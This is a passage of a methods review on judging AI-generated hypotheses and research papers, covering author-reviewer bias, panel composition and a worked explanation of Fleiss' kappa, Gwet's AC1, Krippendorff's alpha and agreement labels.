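Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 (6%) took part. After exclusions, 5,259 scientists remained, with 25,139 sets of ratings. The researchers removed people who:

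- did not get through a test of whether they understood the rating criteria;
- gave identical ratings throughout in under two minutes, when the average was 15 minutes;
- said that they did not fully remember their own paper;
- were dissatisfied with the summary of their paper or hypotheses.

They also dropped ratings that fell outside an author's consent, for example when the author had allowed only open-source models to use the paper.

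These exclusions make the data cleaner, but they leave only reviewers who know the material very well. Participants resembled non-participants in age, publications, citations and previous work involving AI. Attitudes to AI are harder to check. Early versions of the invitation email drew inappropriate messages from some scientists who strongly disliked AI, while enthusiasts sent praise and offers to collaborate.

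#### The effect of resemblance

The researchers scored how similar in meaning each machine hypothesis was to the author's own. They then compared ratings given by the same author, which removes differences between lenient and harsh raters. The table converts their coefficients into the change in rating associated with a 0.1 increase in similarity.

| Rating | Change for 0.1 more similarity |
|---|---|
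| Novelty | −0.32 |
| Feasibility | +0.23 |
| Probability of being true | +0.34 |
| Willingness to pursue, with the other three ratings held equal | +0.13 |

Authors rated hypotheses like their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. They were also more willing to pursue them, by about 0.23 in total. The differences in the three ratings account for roughly 0.10 of that, and the other 0.13 or so remains even when an author rates the hypotheses as equally novel, feasible and probable. Of the three ratings, probability had the strongest link with willingness, at 0.31 per point, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

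Some of this may not be bias. The authors had already written up their research, so many of them knew whether the data had supported their own hypothesis. If so, a similar machine-generated hypothesis was more likely to be true, and the author had better grounds for thinking so than anyone else. A scientist may also be more willing to pursue a familiar idea because the laboratory already has the equipment and skills.

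The novelty ratings are harder to explain. The survey defined novelty as what a hypothesis added to the background and puzzle. The researchers had kept the authors' hypotheses out of both, so matching the author's idea should not in itself have lowered a hypothesis's rating. Authors probably rated such hypotheses lower because they had already thought of the idea. A specialist who had never seen the paper might have found the same hypothesis novel.

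Scientists more familiar with AI, as measured by their number of AI-related papers, were not significantly more willing to pursue the hypotheses after controlling for the other factors. Senior scientists, as measured by citations, were less willing, although their ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability did not differ significantly from those of junior scientists.

#### What the authors knew about the source

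The authors knew from the start of the survey that AI had generated the hypotheses and that some might be intentionally weak. Everyone got the same information, so it cannot easily explain why one author preferred one hypothesis to another. But it could have raised or lowered all the ratings, and Bao and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the quality of the hypotheses from reactions to their origin.

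Authors did not rate any human hypotheses under the same conditions, so the survey cannot show whether the models' hypotheses were as good as people's. The paper's best-known result, that models propose "no effect" hypotheses even less often than scientists do, comes from classifying the texts, not from the ratings.

This study also had no reviewers other than the papers' own authors. It shows how the same author's ratings changed as hypotheses came closer to the author's own, but not how an author's ratings differ from an independent specialist's. Each set of hypotheses normally went to one author, so the survey does not directly measure agreement between reviewers. Bao and colleagues instead used a benchmark from conference peer review, where independent reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better. They recommend blinded comparisons with independent experts as a next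 step.

### Authors grading work on their own question

Authors can also judge a machine's complete answer to a question they have spent months on. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call this a shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer it. The agent never saw the original paper, whose authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

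One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers were confident, at 4 and 5 out of 5. They objected to hand-picked data, conclusions that went far beyond the experiments, and writing that obscured what the agent had done. One reviewer also named earlier work that covered much of the same material.

Kirgis and colleagues chose such reviewers because ordinary blinded peer review is unreliable. When a major conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A reviewer with only a few hours may also miss that a fluent paper answers the wrong question.

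The drawbacks, which the researchers acknowledge, were that the reviewers had already answered the question in their own way and knew an AI had written the papers. The reviewers were also co-authors of the evaluation, and members of the core team were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. The team disclosed this and published the reviews so that others could check them.

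The resemblance effect may appear here too. Both reviewers thought the agent's initial hypotheses were reasonable and noted their similarity to the reviewers' own early approaches. Two reviewers are too few to show that the similarity caused the approval, but Bao and colleagues found the same pattern among thousands.

The rejections are easier to trust because some of the evidence did not depend on the authors' opinions. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have led to automatic rejection. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections. This is limited support because that reviewer might have rejected anything, and a more lenient tool had recommended accepting early drafts. Still, bias would have to be very strong for a good paper to score 1 out of 6 with specific faults that other readers can verify.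 Bias would be a much bigger worry if the scores had been close to the acceptance threshold.

A future study could reduce the problem by adding a specialist who had not worked on the question. That person could read the agent's paper and the original paper without knowing which was which, while the original authors checked both for factual errors.

### How the mix of reviewers sets the result

When familiar and unfamiliar reviewers differ in how they judge machine suggestions relative to human ones, the overall result depends on the proportion of each group in the study. Suppose familiar reviewers accept 40% of machine suggestions and 60% of human ones, while unfamiliar reviewers accept 60% of both. If every reviewer judges the same number of items from each source, the acceptance rates are as follows.

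| Share of familiar reviewers | Machine accepted | Human accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 25% | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| 75% | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| 100% | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

For instance, if a quarter of the panel is familiar, the machine's rate is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 55%. Two research teams could test identical suggestions on reviewers with identical habits, yet one would report a gap three times as large as the other's because their panels had different shares of familiar reviewers. Larger panels would make each team's result more precise but would not remove this difference.

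The correct gap, whether 5 points, 15 or another figure, depends on the claim being made. If the claim is about how clinicians at a hospital will receive the suggestions, the panel should have the same mix of specialists and generalists as the hospital's staff. With one specialist for every nine generalists, the gap would be 2 points. If the claim is about safety, the correct gap depends on why the specialists rejected more machine suggestions. If they noticed real errors that the generalists missed, averaging in the generalists' judgments makes the system look better than it is. If they merely preferred the answer they already knew, their 20-point gap exaggerates the machine's faults.

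These figures assume balanced assignment. If researchers sent the machine's suggestions to specialists as a precaution and gave the human ones to whoever was free, any general harshness among the specialists would widen the gap.

### Recording familiarity and using it in the analysis

Job titles are a poor record of familiarity, because they say nothing about the particular case or system. It is better to ask short factual questions, and to ask about each item where the answer can vary:

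- **Topic:** Have you treated this condition, or published on it, in the past five years?
- **Material:** Had you seen this case, document or dataset before the study?
- **Accepted answer:** Do you know what anyone decided or recommended, or how the case turned out? Did you write any of the suggestions yourself?
- **System:** How often do you use language models? Have you used this system or helped to develop it?

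Researchers should ask most of these questions before reviewers see the suggestions, so that the quality of the suggestions doesn't influence the answers. They should ask whether reviewers recognised a suggestion or its author only after scoring, for the same reason that a blinding check comes after scoring. They can also add measures that don't rely on memory, such as the keyword overlap and citation links used in the grant studies.

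A reviewer's own view of the right answer is harder to record. Reviewers can write it down before they see any suggestions, as the reviewers of the business-school answers did with their checklists. Researchers can then test whether suggestions that resemble it score higher. But writing an answer may commit a reviewer to it. Researchers can test for this by having a random half of the reviewers write their answers first while the other half go straight to scoring.

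The analysis should report the gap between machine and human suggestions separately for familiar and unfamiliar reviewers, then the difference between those gaps. In the example above, the gaps are 20 points and 0, so the difference is 20 points. Researchers should decide beforehand what counts as familiar, because a cutoff chosen to suit the results can make a difference appear or disappear. If each group has enough reviewers, they can also reweight the two groups to match the people who will use the system.

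That last condition is hard to meet. If half of the reviewers are familiar and individual preferences vary equally in both halves, the difference between the two gaps has twice the standard error of the overall gap, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many reviewers. A panel of six can detect only a very large difference at best, and finding no significant difference is weak evidence that there is none.

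Comparing each reviewer's scores on more and less familiar items uses the data more efficiently than comparing different reviewers. Researchers can't randomly assign expertise, but they can randomly assign each reviewer some items close to their expertise and some further from it, as the medical-school competition did. If reviewers choose the items they know best, the familiar group may get harder items, and its lower scores will reflect that difficulty as well as the reviewers' knowledge.

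Removing every familiar reviewer would avoid some bias but, on Li's evidence, could also make the judgments worse. Familiar reviewers can instead give a reason for each rejection, which someone without a stake in the accepted answer can check. For example, another doctor can verify "This dose is too high for a patient with kidney disease", but "we would not do it this way" may only describe a local habit.

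## How Fleiss' kappa is calculated and why skewed ratings distort it

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which reviewers gave the same verdict. It is hard to interpret because reviewers agree on some items by chance. Two people who each accept half of the suggestions at random will agree on 50% of them. If each accepts 70% at random, they will agree on 58%, and if each accepts 90%, they will agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), as Vach and Gerke (2023) calculate in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. Reported agreement of 82% could therefore come from two careful reviewers or from two people who each accepted 90% of the suggestions at random.

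Chance-corrected coefficients allow for the agreement that luck would produce. Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss published in 1971, does this for any number of reviewers:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The top line is the agreement that reviewers achieved beyond chance. The bottom line is the most they could have achieved beyond chance.

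### Twenty suggestions, step by step

Suppose three reviewers mark each of 20 suggestions as useful ("yes") or not useful ("no"), with these results:

| Verdicts on a suggestion | Suggestions | "Yes" ratings | Agreement on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yes | 8 | 24 | 1 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 4 | 8 | 1/3 |
| 1 yes, 2 no | 3 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 no | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The calculation has four steps.

1. **Agreement on each suggestion.** Three reviewers make three pairs. If all three give the same verdict, all three pairs agree. If they split 2–1, only one pair agrees, so agreement is 1/3. With more reviewers or categories, the formula is Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1), where n is the number of reviewers and nⱼ is the number who chose category j.
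2. **Observed agreement.** This is the average over all the suggestions. Thirteen were unanimous and seven were split, which gives (13 × 1 + 7 × 1/3) / 20 = 0.767.
3. **Chance agreement.** Reviewers said yes in 35 of 60 ratings (0.583) and no in 25 (0.417). Two verdicts drawn at random in those proportions would match with probability 0.583² + 0.417² = 0.514.
4. **Kappa.** The result is (0.767 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.253 / 0.486 = 0.52.

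The reviewers achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. *Measurement in Health and Disease* explains that, for two reviewers, the lowest possible value is −(chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). This minimum changes with the proportions of yes and no, so it is not fixed at −1 as it is for a correlation.

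### What the calculation assumes

Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every item, but different reviewers can rate different items. It also assumes that reviewers judged independently and that the categories have no order. On a five-point scale, it counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5.

Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from the overall proportions of yes and no, as if the reviewers were interchangeable. This is its main difference from the older Cohen's kappa (1960), which compares two particular reviewers and uses each one's own proportions. Gwet (2020) points out in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that with two reviewers, Fleiss' kappa reduces to Scott's pi (1955), which also pools the proportions. It does not reduce to Cohen's kappa, although it is often described as Cohen's kappa for larger panels.

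The difference matters when one reviewer is stricter than the other. Suppose reviewer A accepts 80% of the suggestions and reviewer B accepts 40%, and A accepts every suggestion that B accepts. They agree on 60% of the suggestions, the most possible with those acceptance rates. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, so Cohen's kappa is 0.29. Pooling the two reviewers' ratings gives an overall acceptance rate of 60%, a chance agreement of 0.52 and a kappa of 0.17.

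Fleiss' kappa therefore falls more when reviewers differ in strictness. That is appropriate when each suggestion goes to whichever reviewers are free, because an author's result then depends on who gets the suggestion. If the same reviewers judge every suggestion, researchers can use Conger's 1980 version of Cohen's kappa for several reviewers.

### Why the interval is so wide

The kappa of 0.52 comes from 20 suggestions, and another 20 from the same system would probably give a different value. Gwet provides a way to calculate this uncertainty. Each item makes a contribution, cᵢ, to kappa:

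cᵢ = κᵢ − 2 × (1 − κ) × (eᵢ − e) / (1 − e).

Here κ is the overall kappa, e is chance agreement, and κᵢ is the kappa formula applied to the agreement on item i alone. eᵢ is the average, across the verdicts item i received, of each verdict's overall proportion, so a suggestion with three yes verdicts has an eᵢ of 0.583. The items' contributions average to κ, and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items.

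In the example, the contributions are 0.86 for a unanimous yes, 1.19 for a unanimous no, −0.40 for a 2–1 yes and −0.29 for a 2–1 no. Their standard deviation is 0.67, so the standard error is 0.67 / √20 = 0.15. The approximate 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8.

The interval is this wide because a few suggestions can change the result. Replacing one unanimous verdict with a split one would lower kappa by about 0.07. If 35% of a system's suggestions split the panel, a sample of 20 will contain seven split verdicts on average, but three or eleven would not be surprising. A difference of four would move kappa by nearly 0.3. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.1 would take about 180 suggestions. Even then, the interval would apply only to these three reviewers, because the calculation treats them as fixed.

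Software sometimes prints a different standard error, which Fleiss and colleagues derived in 1979 to test for agreement beyond chance. It is valid only if the true kappa is zero, but researchers have widely used it to make confidence intervals. When Gwet simulated seven reviewers sorting 20 items into five categories, intervals meant to contain the true kappa 95% of the time did so only 57% of the time with the older formula, compared with 94% with the new one. The older formula is less inaccurate in the example above, where it gives a standard error of 0.13 instead of 0.15.

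### The same agreement with skewed ratings

Now suppose a second panel of three reviewers rates 20 suggestions from a better system. All three say yes to 13 of them, and they split 2–1 for yes on the other seven. The numbers of unanimous and split suggestions are the same as before, so observed agreement is still 0.767. But 53 of the 60 ratings are now yes, and two ratings drawn at random in those proportions would match with probability 0.883² + 0.117² = 0.794. Kappa is (0.767 − 0.794) / (1 − 0.794) = −0.13.

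It looks strange that the same amount of agreement can give either 0.52 or −0.13. The agreement on each verdict, taken separately, makes the difference clearer:

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that were yes | 35 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Observed agreement | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| Chance agreement | 0.514 | 0.794 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.52 | −0.13 |
| When one reviewer says yes, chance that another does | 0.80 | 0.87 |
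| When one reviewer says no, chance that another does | 0.72 | 0 |

In the second panel, the seven noes fell on seven different suggestions, which is the lowest agreement possible with seven noes. Because no two reviewers rejected the same suggestion, the panel gives no consistent indication of which suggestions are bad.

Kappa is also unstable when one verdict is rare. If three of those seven noes had fallen on the same suggestion, the proportions of yes and no would be unchanged, but observed agreement would be 0.867 and kappa would be 0.35. Changing the verdicts on three suggestions would have moved kappa from negative to clearly positive.

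The usual confidence interval can hide this instability. For the second panel, Gwet's formula gives a standard error of only 0.05 and an interval from about −0.23 to −0.03, which looks more precise than the first panel's. The sample contains no suggestion that two reviewers rejected, so the formula cannot reflect how much one such suggestion would change kappa. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, found the same problem in a simulation with two reviewers and 20 items, 95% of which belonged in one category. The true variance of the pooled kappa was almost five times the average estimate.

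### The dispute over chance agreement

Feinstein and Cicchetti described such results as a paradox in 1990, in a pair of papers called *High agreement but low kappa*. To address it, they suggested reporting agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately, as in the last two rows of the table above.

Gwet instead proposed a new coefficient, AC1. In one of the paper's examples, two reviewers rated 125 items. Both said yes to 118 and they disagreed about the other seven. They agreed 94.4% of the time, yet the pooled kappa is −0.03, while AC1 is 0.94.

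The best argument for replacing kappa concerns reviewers whose skill stays the same while the items change. Suppose two reviewers each judge 90% of suggestions correctly, whether the suggestion is useful or not, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree 82% of the time however many of the suggestions are useful. Gwet's equations then give the following values:

| | Half of suggestions useful | 95% of suggestions useful |
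|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| AC1 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Kappa falls by more than half although the reviewers are no worse at their job. When ratings are skewed, a low kappa can therefore result from careless reviewers or from careful ones who had few bad suggestions to find. For the same reason, it is risky to compare kappas from studies with different proportions of good suggestions.

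Gwet argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement because it treats every rating as a possible guess. AC1 instead assumes that reviewers toss a coin when they are unsure and are otherwise right. Two reviewers can then agree by chance only if at least one of them guesses, and they do so in half of those cases. Nobody can observe how often reviewers guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the ratings are spread. With two categories, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of yes ratings. Half of this, 2p(1 − p), is the chance agreement used in the usual formula.

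For the second panel, AC1's chance agreement is 2 × 0.883 × 0.117 = 0.206, compared with kappa's 0.794. The two numbers add up to 1, which is the basis of Vach and Gerke's main objection. If two reviewers say yes at random with probability p, they will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As ratings become more skewed, reviewers agree by chance more often, but AC1 subtracts less for it.

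In an example from Vach and Gerke, two reviewers each accept 90% of the items and reject entirely different ones. They agree on 80% of the items, the lowest agreement possible at those acceptance rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. If they had accepted 90% at random, AC1 would be 0.78, so reviewers can get a high AC1 without reading the items.

Gwet also reported simulations in which AC1 came within about 2% of the true reliability on average, while kappa was 32% to 63% too low. Vach and Gerke reply that the "true" value came from the same model of guessing and certainty that produced AC1, so AC1's closer match was to be expected.

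That model also fits machine-generated suggestions poorly. It assumes that reviewers who are sure of their verdicts are right, and so always agree. But two confident doctors can easily disagree about a treatment when there is no answer key. The estimate of guessing is also doubtful. For the first panel it is 4 × 0.583 × 0.417 = 0.97, which implies that at least one reviewer guessed in 97% of comparisons. A simpler explanation for the even mix of verdicts is that about half of the suggestions were useful. However, Gwet intended the estimate mainly for skewed data, where an even mix would be suspicious.

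The fall in kappa in Gwet's own example also reflects a real problem, because the reviewers' rejections become much less reliable even though their skill hasn't changed. When 95% of suggestions are useful, reviewers who are right 90% of the time reject 14% of suggestions, and about two thirds of those rejections are mistakes (9.5 of the 14 percentage points). The lower kappa is therefore the more useful warning for researchers who want to know whether a panel can pick out the bad suggestions.

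The G-index of Holley and Guilford uses neither estimate and instead assumes that every category is equally likely by chance. For three or more reviewers, one can apply the same correction to average pairwise agreement. The next table gives the results for both panels, along with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For complete yes-or-no data, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small adjustment for sample size.

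| Coefficient | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.52 | −0.13 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 | −0.11 |
| G-index | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| AC1 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The choice hardly matters for the first panel. For the second, it decides whether a paper reports no agreement or a lot of it.

AC1 and the G-index also depend on how many categories the form offers, including any that nobody uses. For more than two categories, AC1's chance agreement is Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (q − 1), where pₖ is the proportion of ratings in category k and q is the number of categories. If the first panel's form had included an "unsure" box that nobody ticked, AC1 would have risen from 0.55 to 0.69, while kappa would have stayed at 0.52.

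Differences of this size also appear in real data. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, reports diagnoses of personality disorders by pairs of clinicians. For schizoid personality disorder, one pair had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, enough to change the verbal label from "moderate" to "substantial". The paper argues that the higher value is more reasonable because it is closer to the raw agreement. But raw agreement includes agreement by chance, so closeness to it is a weak argument for a coefficient meant to correct for chance. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against comparing AC1 with kappa or applying kappa's labels to AC1, as do Vach and Gerke.

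### Therapy plans and paraphrased sentences

Ratings of machine-generated suggestions often cluster near the top of the scale, as they did in the study of treatment plans for body dysmorphic disorder. Jonathan and colleagues had planned to report intraclass correlations but found them uninterpretable because nearly every score was a 4 or a 5. They reported AC2 instead, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit when two scores are close.

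| Quality | Scores of 5 | AC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 90% | 0.98 |
| Relevance | – | 0.95 |
| Specificity | – | 0.92 |
| Overall quality | – | 0.90 |
| Variability | 47% | 0.86 |

Another study had similar ratings but a very different coefficient. *Rent-a-RAG* (Goultiaev Tolstokorov, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of marking documents, by having a language model paraphrase them, so that their owners can detect unpaid use. The paraphrases must keep the original meaning, so five volunteers compared original sentences with their paraphrases and scored from 1 to 5 how much information the two shared. Forty-eight pairs received two ratings. The average score over all the ratings was 4.69, and Krippendorff's alpha was −0.14.

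Goultiaev Tolstokorov and colleagues attribute the negative value to a ceiling effect rather than real disagreement. Nearly every pair scored 4 or 5, so scores varied too little between pairs for alpha to be informative. That is a fair reason not to call the volunteers careless, and they also passed hidden checks that required a high score for identical sentences and a low one for unrelated sentences. Including those easy items in the calculation would probably have made alpha much higher, because the volunteers agreed about large differences. But the result still gives no evidence that they could agree on which paraphrases had lost some information.

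The AC2 values for the therapy plans look much better, but they do not show that those reviewers could tell better plans from worse ones either. On a five-point scale, AC2's usual weights count a 4 and a 5 as 90% agreement. When almost all scores are 4 or 5, observed agreement must therefore be close to or above 90%, regardless of which plans get which score. Jonathan and colleagues found that most pairs of scores in their own study were within one point of each other, and they similarly say this would be expected largely by default.

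Their published counts make it possible to calculate Fleiss' kappa for a stricter question, whether a plan deserved a 5 or something lower.

| Scores on a plan | Plans, safety | Plans, variability |
|---|---|---|
| Three 5s | 64 | 5 |
| Two 5s, one lower | 25 | 32 |
| One 5, two lower | 1 | 47 |
| Three lower | 0 | 6 |
| **Observed agreement** | 0.807 | 0.415 |
| **Chance agreement** | 0.820 | 0.502 |
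| **Fleiss' kappa** | −0.07 | −0.18 |

These values are close to the alpha of −0.14 in the paraphrase study. Skew could explain the result for safety, where 90% of the scores were 5, but not the result for variability, where about half the scores were 5 and the rest were lower. Even AC1 is −0.17 for variability. The AC2 of 0.86 is high because it gives partial credit and the raters didn't use the lower half of the scale.

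A difference in strictness may be responsible. If one reviewer usually gave 4s and another usually gave 5s, they would produce many split verdicts and few unanimous ones. The reviewers had a written rubric but had not practised on example plans or discussed their scoring beforehand. Doing so might have brought their standards closer together.

Agreement on individual plans was low, so the ratings are a poor guide to which plan in a group is safest, but they can still support a claim about the group. The average safety score for GPT-5's plans was 0.25 points lower for patients with no insight than for those with good insight, a difference too consistent to be luck. Yet only one of the 26 plans that got a safety score below 5 got one from more than one reviewer. Perhaps only one reviewer worried about the patients with no insight.

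### Choosing a coefficient before seeing the ratings

The type of rating narrows the choice of coefficient:

| Ratings | Usual coefficient |
|---|---|
| Unordered categories, the same two reviewers throughout | Cohen's kappa |
| Unordered categories, three or more reviewers | Fleiss' kappa |
| Ordered categories, two reviewers | Weighted kappa |
| Any kind of scale, some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
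| Numerical scores, especially if the study will average them | Intraclass correlation |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that nearly match, and researchers must decide how much. In the simulations Cicchetti and Fleiss ran for *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, weighted kappa needed at least 20 to 100 items, depending on the number of points on the scale. Researchers who report an intraclass correlation must say whether it applies to one reviewer or, as in the alert study, to the panel's average.

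*Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reports that one form of the intraclass correlation for yes-or-no ratings is algebraically equivalent to Scott's pi. For the first panel above, the ordinary intraclass correlation is 0.54, close to its Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. That kappa can therefore stand in for the within-item correlation used earlier to reduce 60 ratings to about 29 independent ones. When skewed ratings produce a low kappa, switching to an intraclass correlation or alpha will not solve the problem, because all of these coefficients compare differences between items with disagreements about the same item. If the items hardly differ, they will all be low.

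AC1 and raw agreement behave differently from kappa, so researchers who choose a statistic after seeing the ratings can nearly always find one that gives a higher number. They may do this without intending to mislead anyone, because a negative kappa beside 77% agreement looks like a fault in the statistic, and there are published arguments for replacing it.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) shows how such a change can affect a study's conclusion. The researchers tested whether language models could assess papers on a possible viral cause of breast cancer as well as specialists could. Three experts from a group of seven answered questions about each of 24 papers, and four models answered the same questions.

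The researchers first measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.34 on the multiple-choice questions. They considered this misleading because the experts had reached consensus on 310 of 336 answers (92%), and one different answer among three had a large effect on the coefficient. They then designed their own measures. For multiple-choice questions, they used the proportion of pairs with matching answers, without correcting for chance.

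But "consensus" meant that at least two of the three experts agreed. On a yes-or-no question, three people always meet this standard, even if they answer at random. With four equally popular options, random answers would meet it 62% of the time, and if one option drew 70% of the answers and the others 10% each, 87% of the time. The 92% is therefore much weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. One different answer among three should also lower measured agreement substantially, because it means that two of the three pairs disagree.

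The missing correction matters for the comparison with the models. The researchers added each model's answers to the experts' and checked whether average agreement fell. On the multiple-choice questions, it rose when they added GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Both models may have read the papers well, but a program that always chose the most common answer to each question could also raise agreement without reading anything. Comparing the models with such a program would have helped to rule out the possibility that they scored well just by choosing common answers.

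The experts agreed unanimously on at least half of the multiple-choice answers, so their answers were not random, and some of the low alpha may come from skewed answers. The researchers reported the alpha and their reason for abandoning it, so readers can judge that decision. They could have kept alpha as the main measure and added the matching scores beside it. Goultiaev Tolstokorov and colleagues came close to this by publishing their negative alpha and explaining why they thought it was uninformative.

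In the study plan, researchers should specify the coefficient, the weights for near misses, any merging of categories and the method for the confidence interval. They can also state what they will do if ratings bunch together, such as reporting agreement on each verdict separately. A pilot with a few dozen items would often reveal bunching in time to choose a finer scale or add some deliberately weak suggestions. The paper should include the number of items with each combination of ratings, as in the tables above, so that readers can calculate any of these coefficients themselves.

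## What moderate agreement shows and does not show

Papers usually attach a word to an agreement coefficient, and for a kappa of 0.52, like the first example panel's, the word is "moderate". It comes from a scale that its inventors called arbitrary. A panel could have this kappa whether its majority is right 95% of the time or no more often than chance.

### Where the label comes from

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, wanted consistent wording for discussing one example, and divided kappa into six bands. Altman adapted the bands slightly in 1991, and *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* sets the two versions side by side:

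| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good |

Landis and Koch called the divisions in their kappa scale "clearly arbitrary". They offered no data to show that a kappa of 0.41, which the scale labels "moderate", is adequate for any purpose for which 0.40, labelled "fair", is inadequate.

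Their example shows that regrouping the categories can change the label. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, read the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and classified each patient's multiple sclerosis as certain, probable, possible or doubtful. They chose the same category for 64 patients (43%), which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, at the bottom of "fair". Merging "certain" with "probable" and "possible" with "doubtful" raises kappa to 0.41, which is "moderate", although the neurologists' judgments are unchanged.

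Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha coefficient, set a stricter standard of at least 0.8 and accepted values down to 0.667 only for tentative conclusions. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), a study of language models as evaluators, treats 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold. The first panel's alpha of 0.53, though "moderate" on one scale, is below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions.

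Neither scale accounts for how the ratings will be used. A hospital that lets a single reviewer approve each change to a drug alert needs much higher agreement than a laboratory that averages ten opinions to decide which hypotheses to discuss. A paper can omit the labels without losing information, provided it reports the coefficient, its interval and the counts used to calculate it.

### What a kappa near 0.5 does show

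If reviewers gave their verdicts at random, kappa would be close to zero. The first panel's 95% interval ran from 0.2 to 0.8, so chance is unlikely to explain its kappa of 0.52. Something about the suggestions must have influenced all three reviewers in the same direction.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. Pairs of reviewers on the first panel disagreed in 23.3% of comparisons, while verdicts assigned at random in the same proportions would have disagreed in 48.6%. The reviewers disagreed 48% as often as chance would predict, so kappa is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52.

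That figure is an average, and agreement may vary a lot between suggestions. Suppose usefulness is obvious to every reviewer for 52% of the suggestions, and each reviewer tosses a coin for the rest. Two reviewers would then agree on all of the obvious suggestions and about half of the others, or 76% overall. If yes and no are equally common, kappa is (0.76 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.52. This counts as moderate agreement, although agreement is perfect on the obvious suggestions and no better than chance on the others. The others probably matter more, because nobody needs a panel to judge the obvious ones.

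With three reviewers per suggestion, a kappa of 0.52 implies that about 64% of the verdicts will be unanimous, whether the reviewers are equally reliable on every suggestion or perfectly reliable on half of them and completely unreliable on the rest. Researchers would need more reviewers for each suggestion to tell these two situations apart.

### Agreement without accuracy

Agreement can be turned into an estimate of accuracy, but only with strong assumptions. Suppose that half of the suggestions really are useful, that each reviewer is right with probability *a* on every suggestion, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

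observed agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

Chance agreement is 0.5, because yes and no are equally common. Putting both into the formula for kappa gives

kappa = (a² + (1 − a)² − 0.5) / 0.5 = (2a − 1)².

For a kappa of 0.52, 2a − 1 is 0.72 and *a* is 0.86. The majority of three reviewers is right when at least two are right, which has probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a), or about 95%, so on these assumptions a panel with "moderate" agreement is very accurate.

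The equation has a second solution, in which reviewers are right only 14% of the time. Their kappa is also 0.52, because they agree on the wrong answer as often as the more accurate reviewers agree on the right one. Kappa is the same for both panels because its calculation does not use the correct answers.

A less extreme possibility is that reviewers follow a cue unrelated to quality, such as length or a confident tone. Suppose half of the suggestions are long, useful and useless suggestions are equally likely to be long, and each reviewer independently says yes to long suggestions and no to short ones 86% of the time. The reviewers agree exactly as often as before, so kappa is still 0.52, but each reviewer and the majority are right only 50% of the time. This is a *shared error*, a mistake or preference that reviewers have in common, which raises agreement without raising accuracy.

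The next table gives the accuracy of four panels, all with a kappa of 0.52.

| What the reviewers respond to | Each reviewer right | Majority of three right |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, equally well on every suggestion | 86% | 95% |
| Quality, but only on the obvious 52% of suggestions | 76% | 76% |
| A cue that matches quality 70% of the time | 64% | 68% |
| A cue unrelated to quality | 50% | 50% |

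A study with lower agreement can have the more accurate panel. In the third row, the majority would be right at most 70% of the time even with a hundred reviewers, because they would all be following the same imperfect cue. Three reviewers who met the first row's assumptions and had a kappa of only 0.25 would each be right 75% of the time, and their majority would be right 84% of the time.

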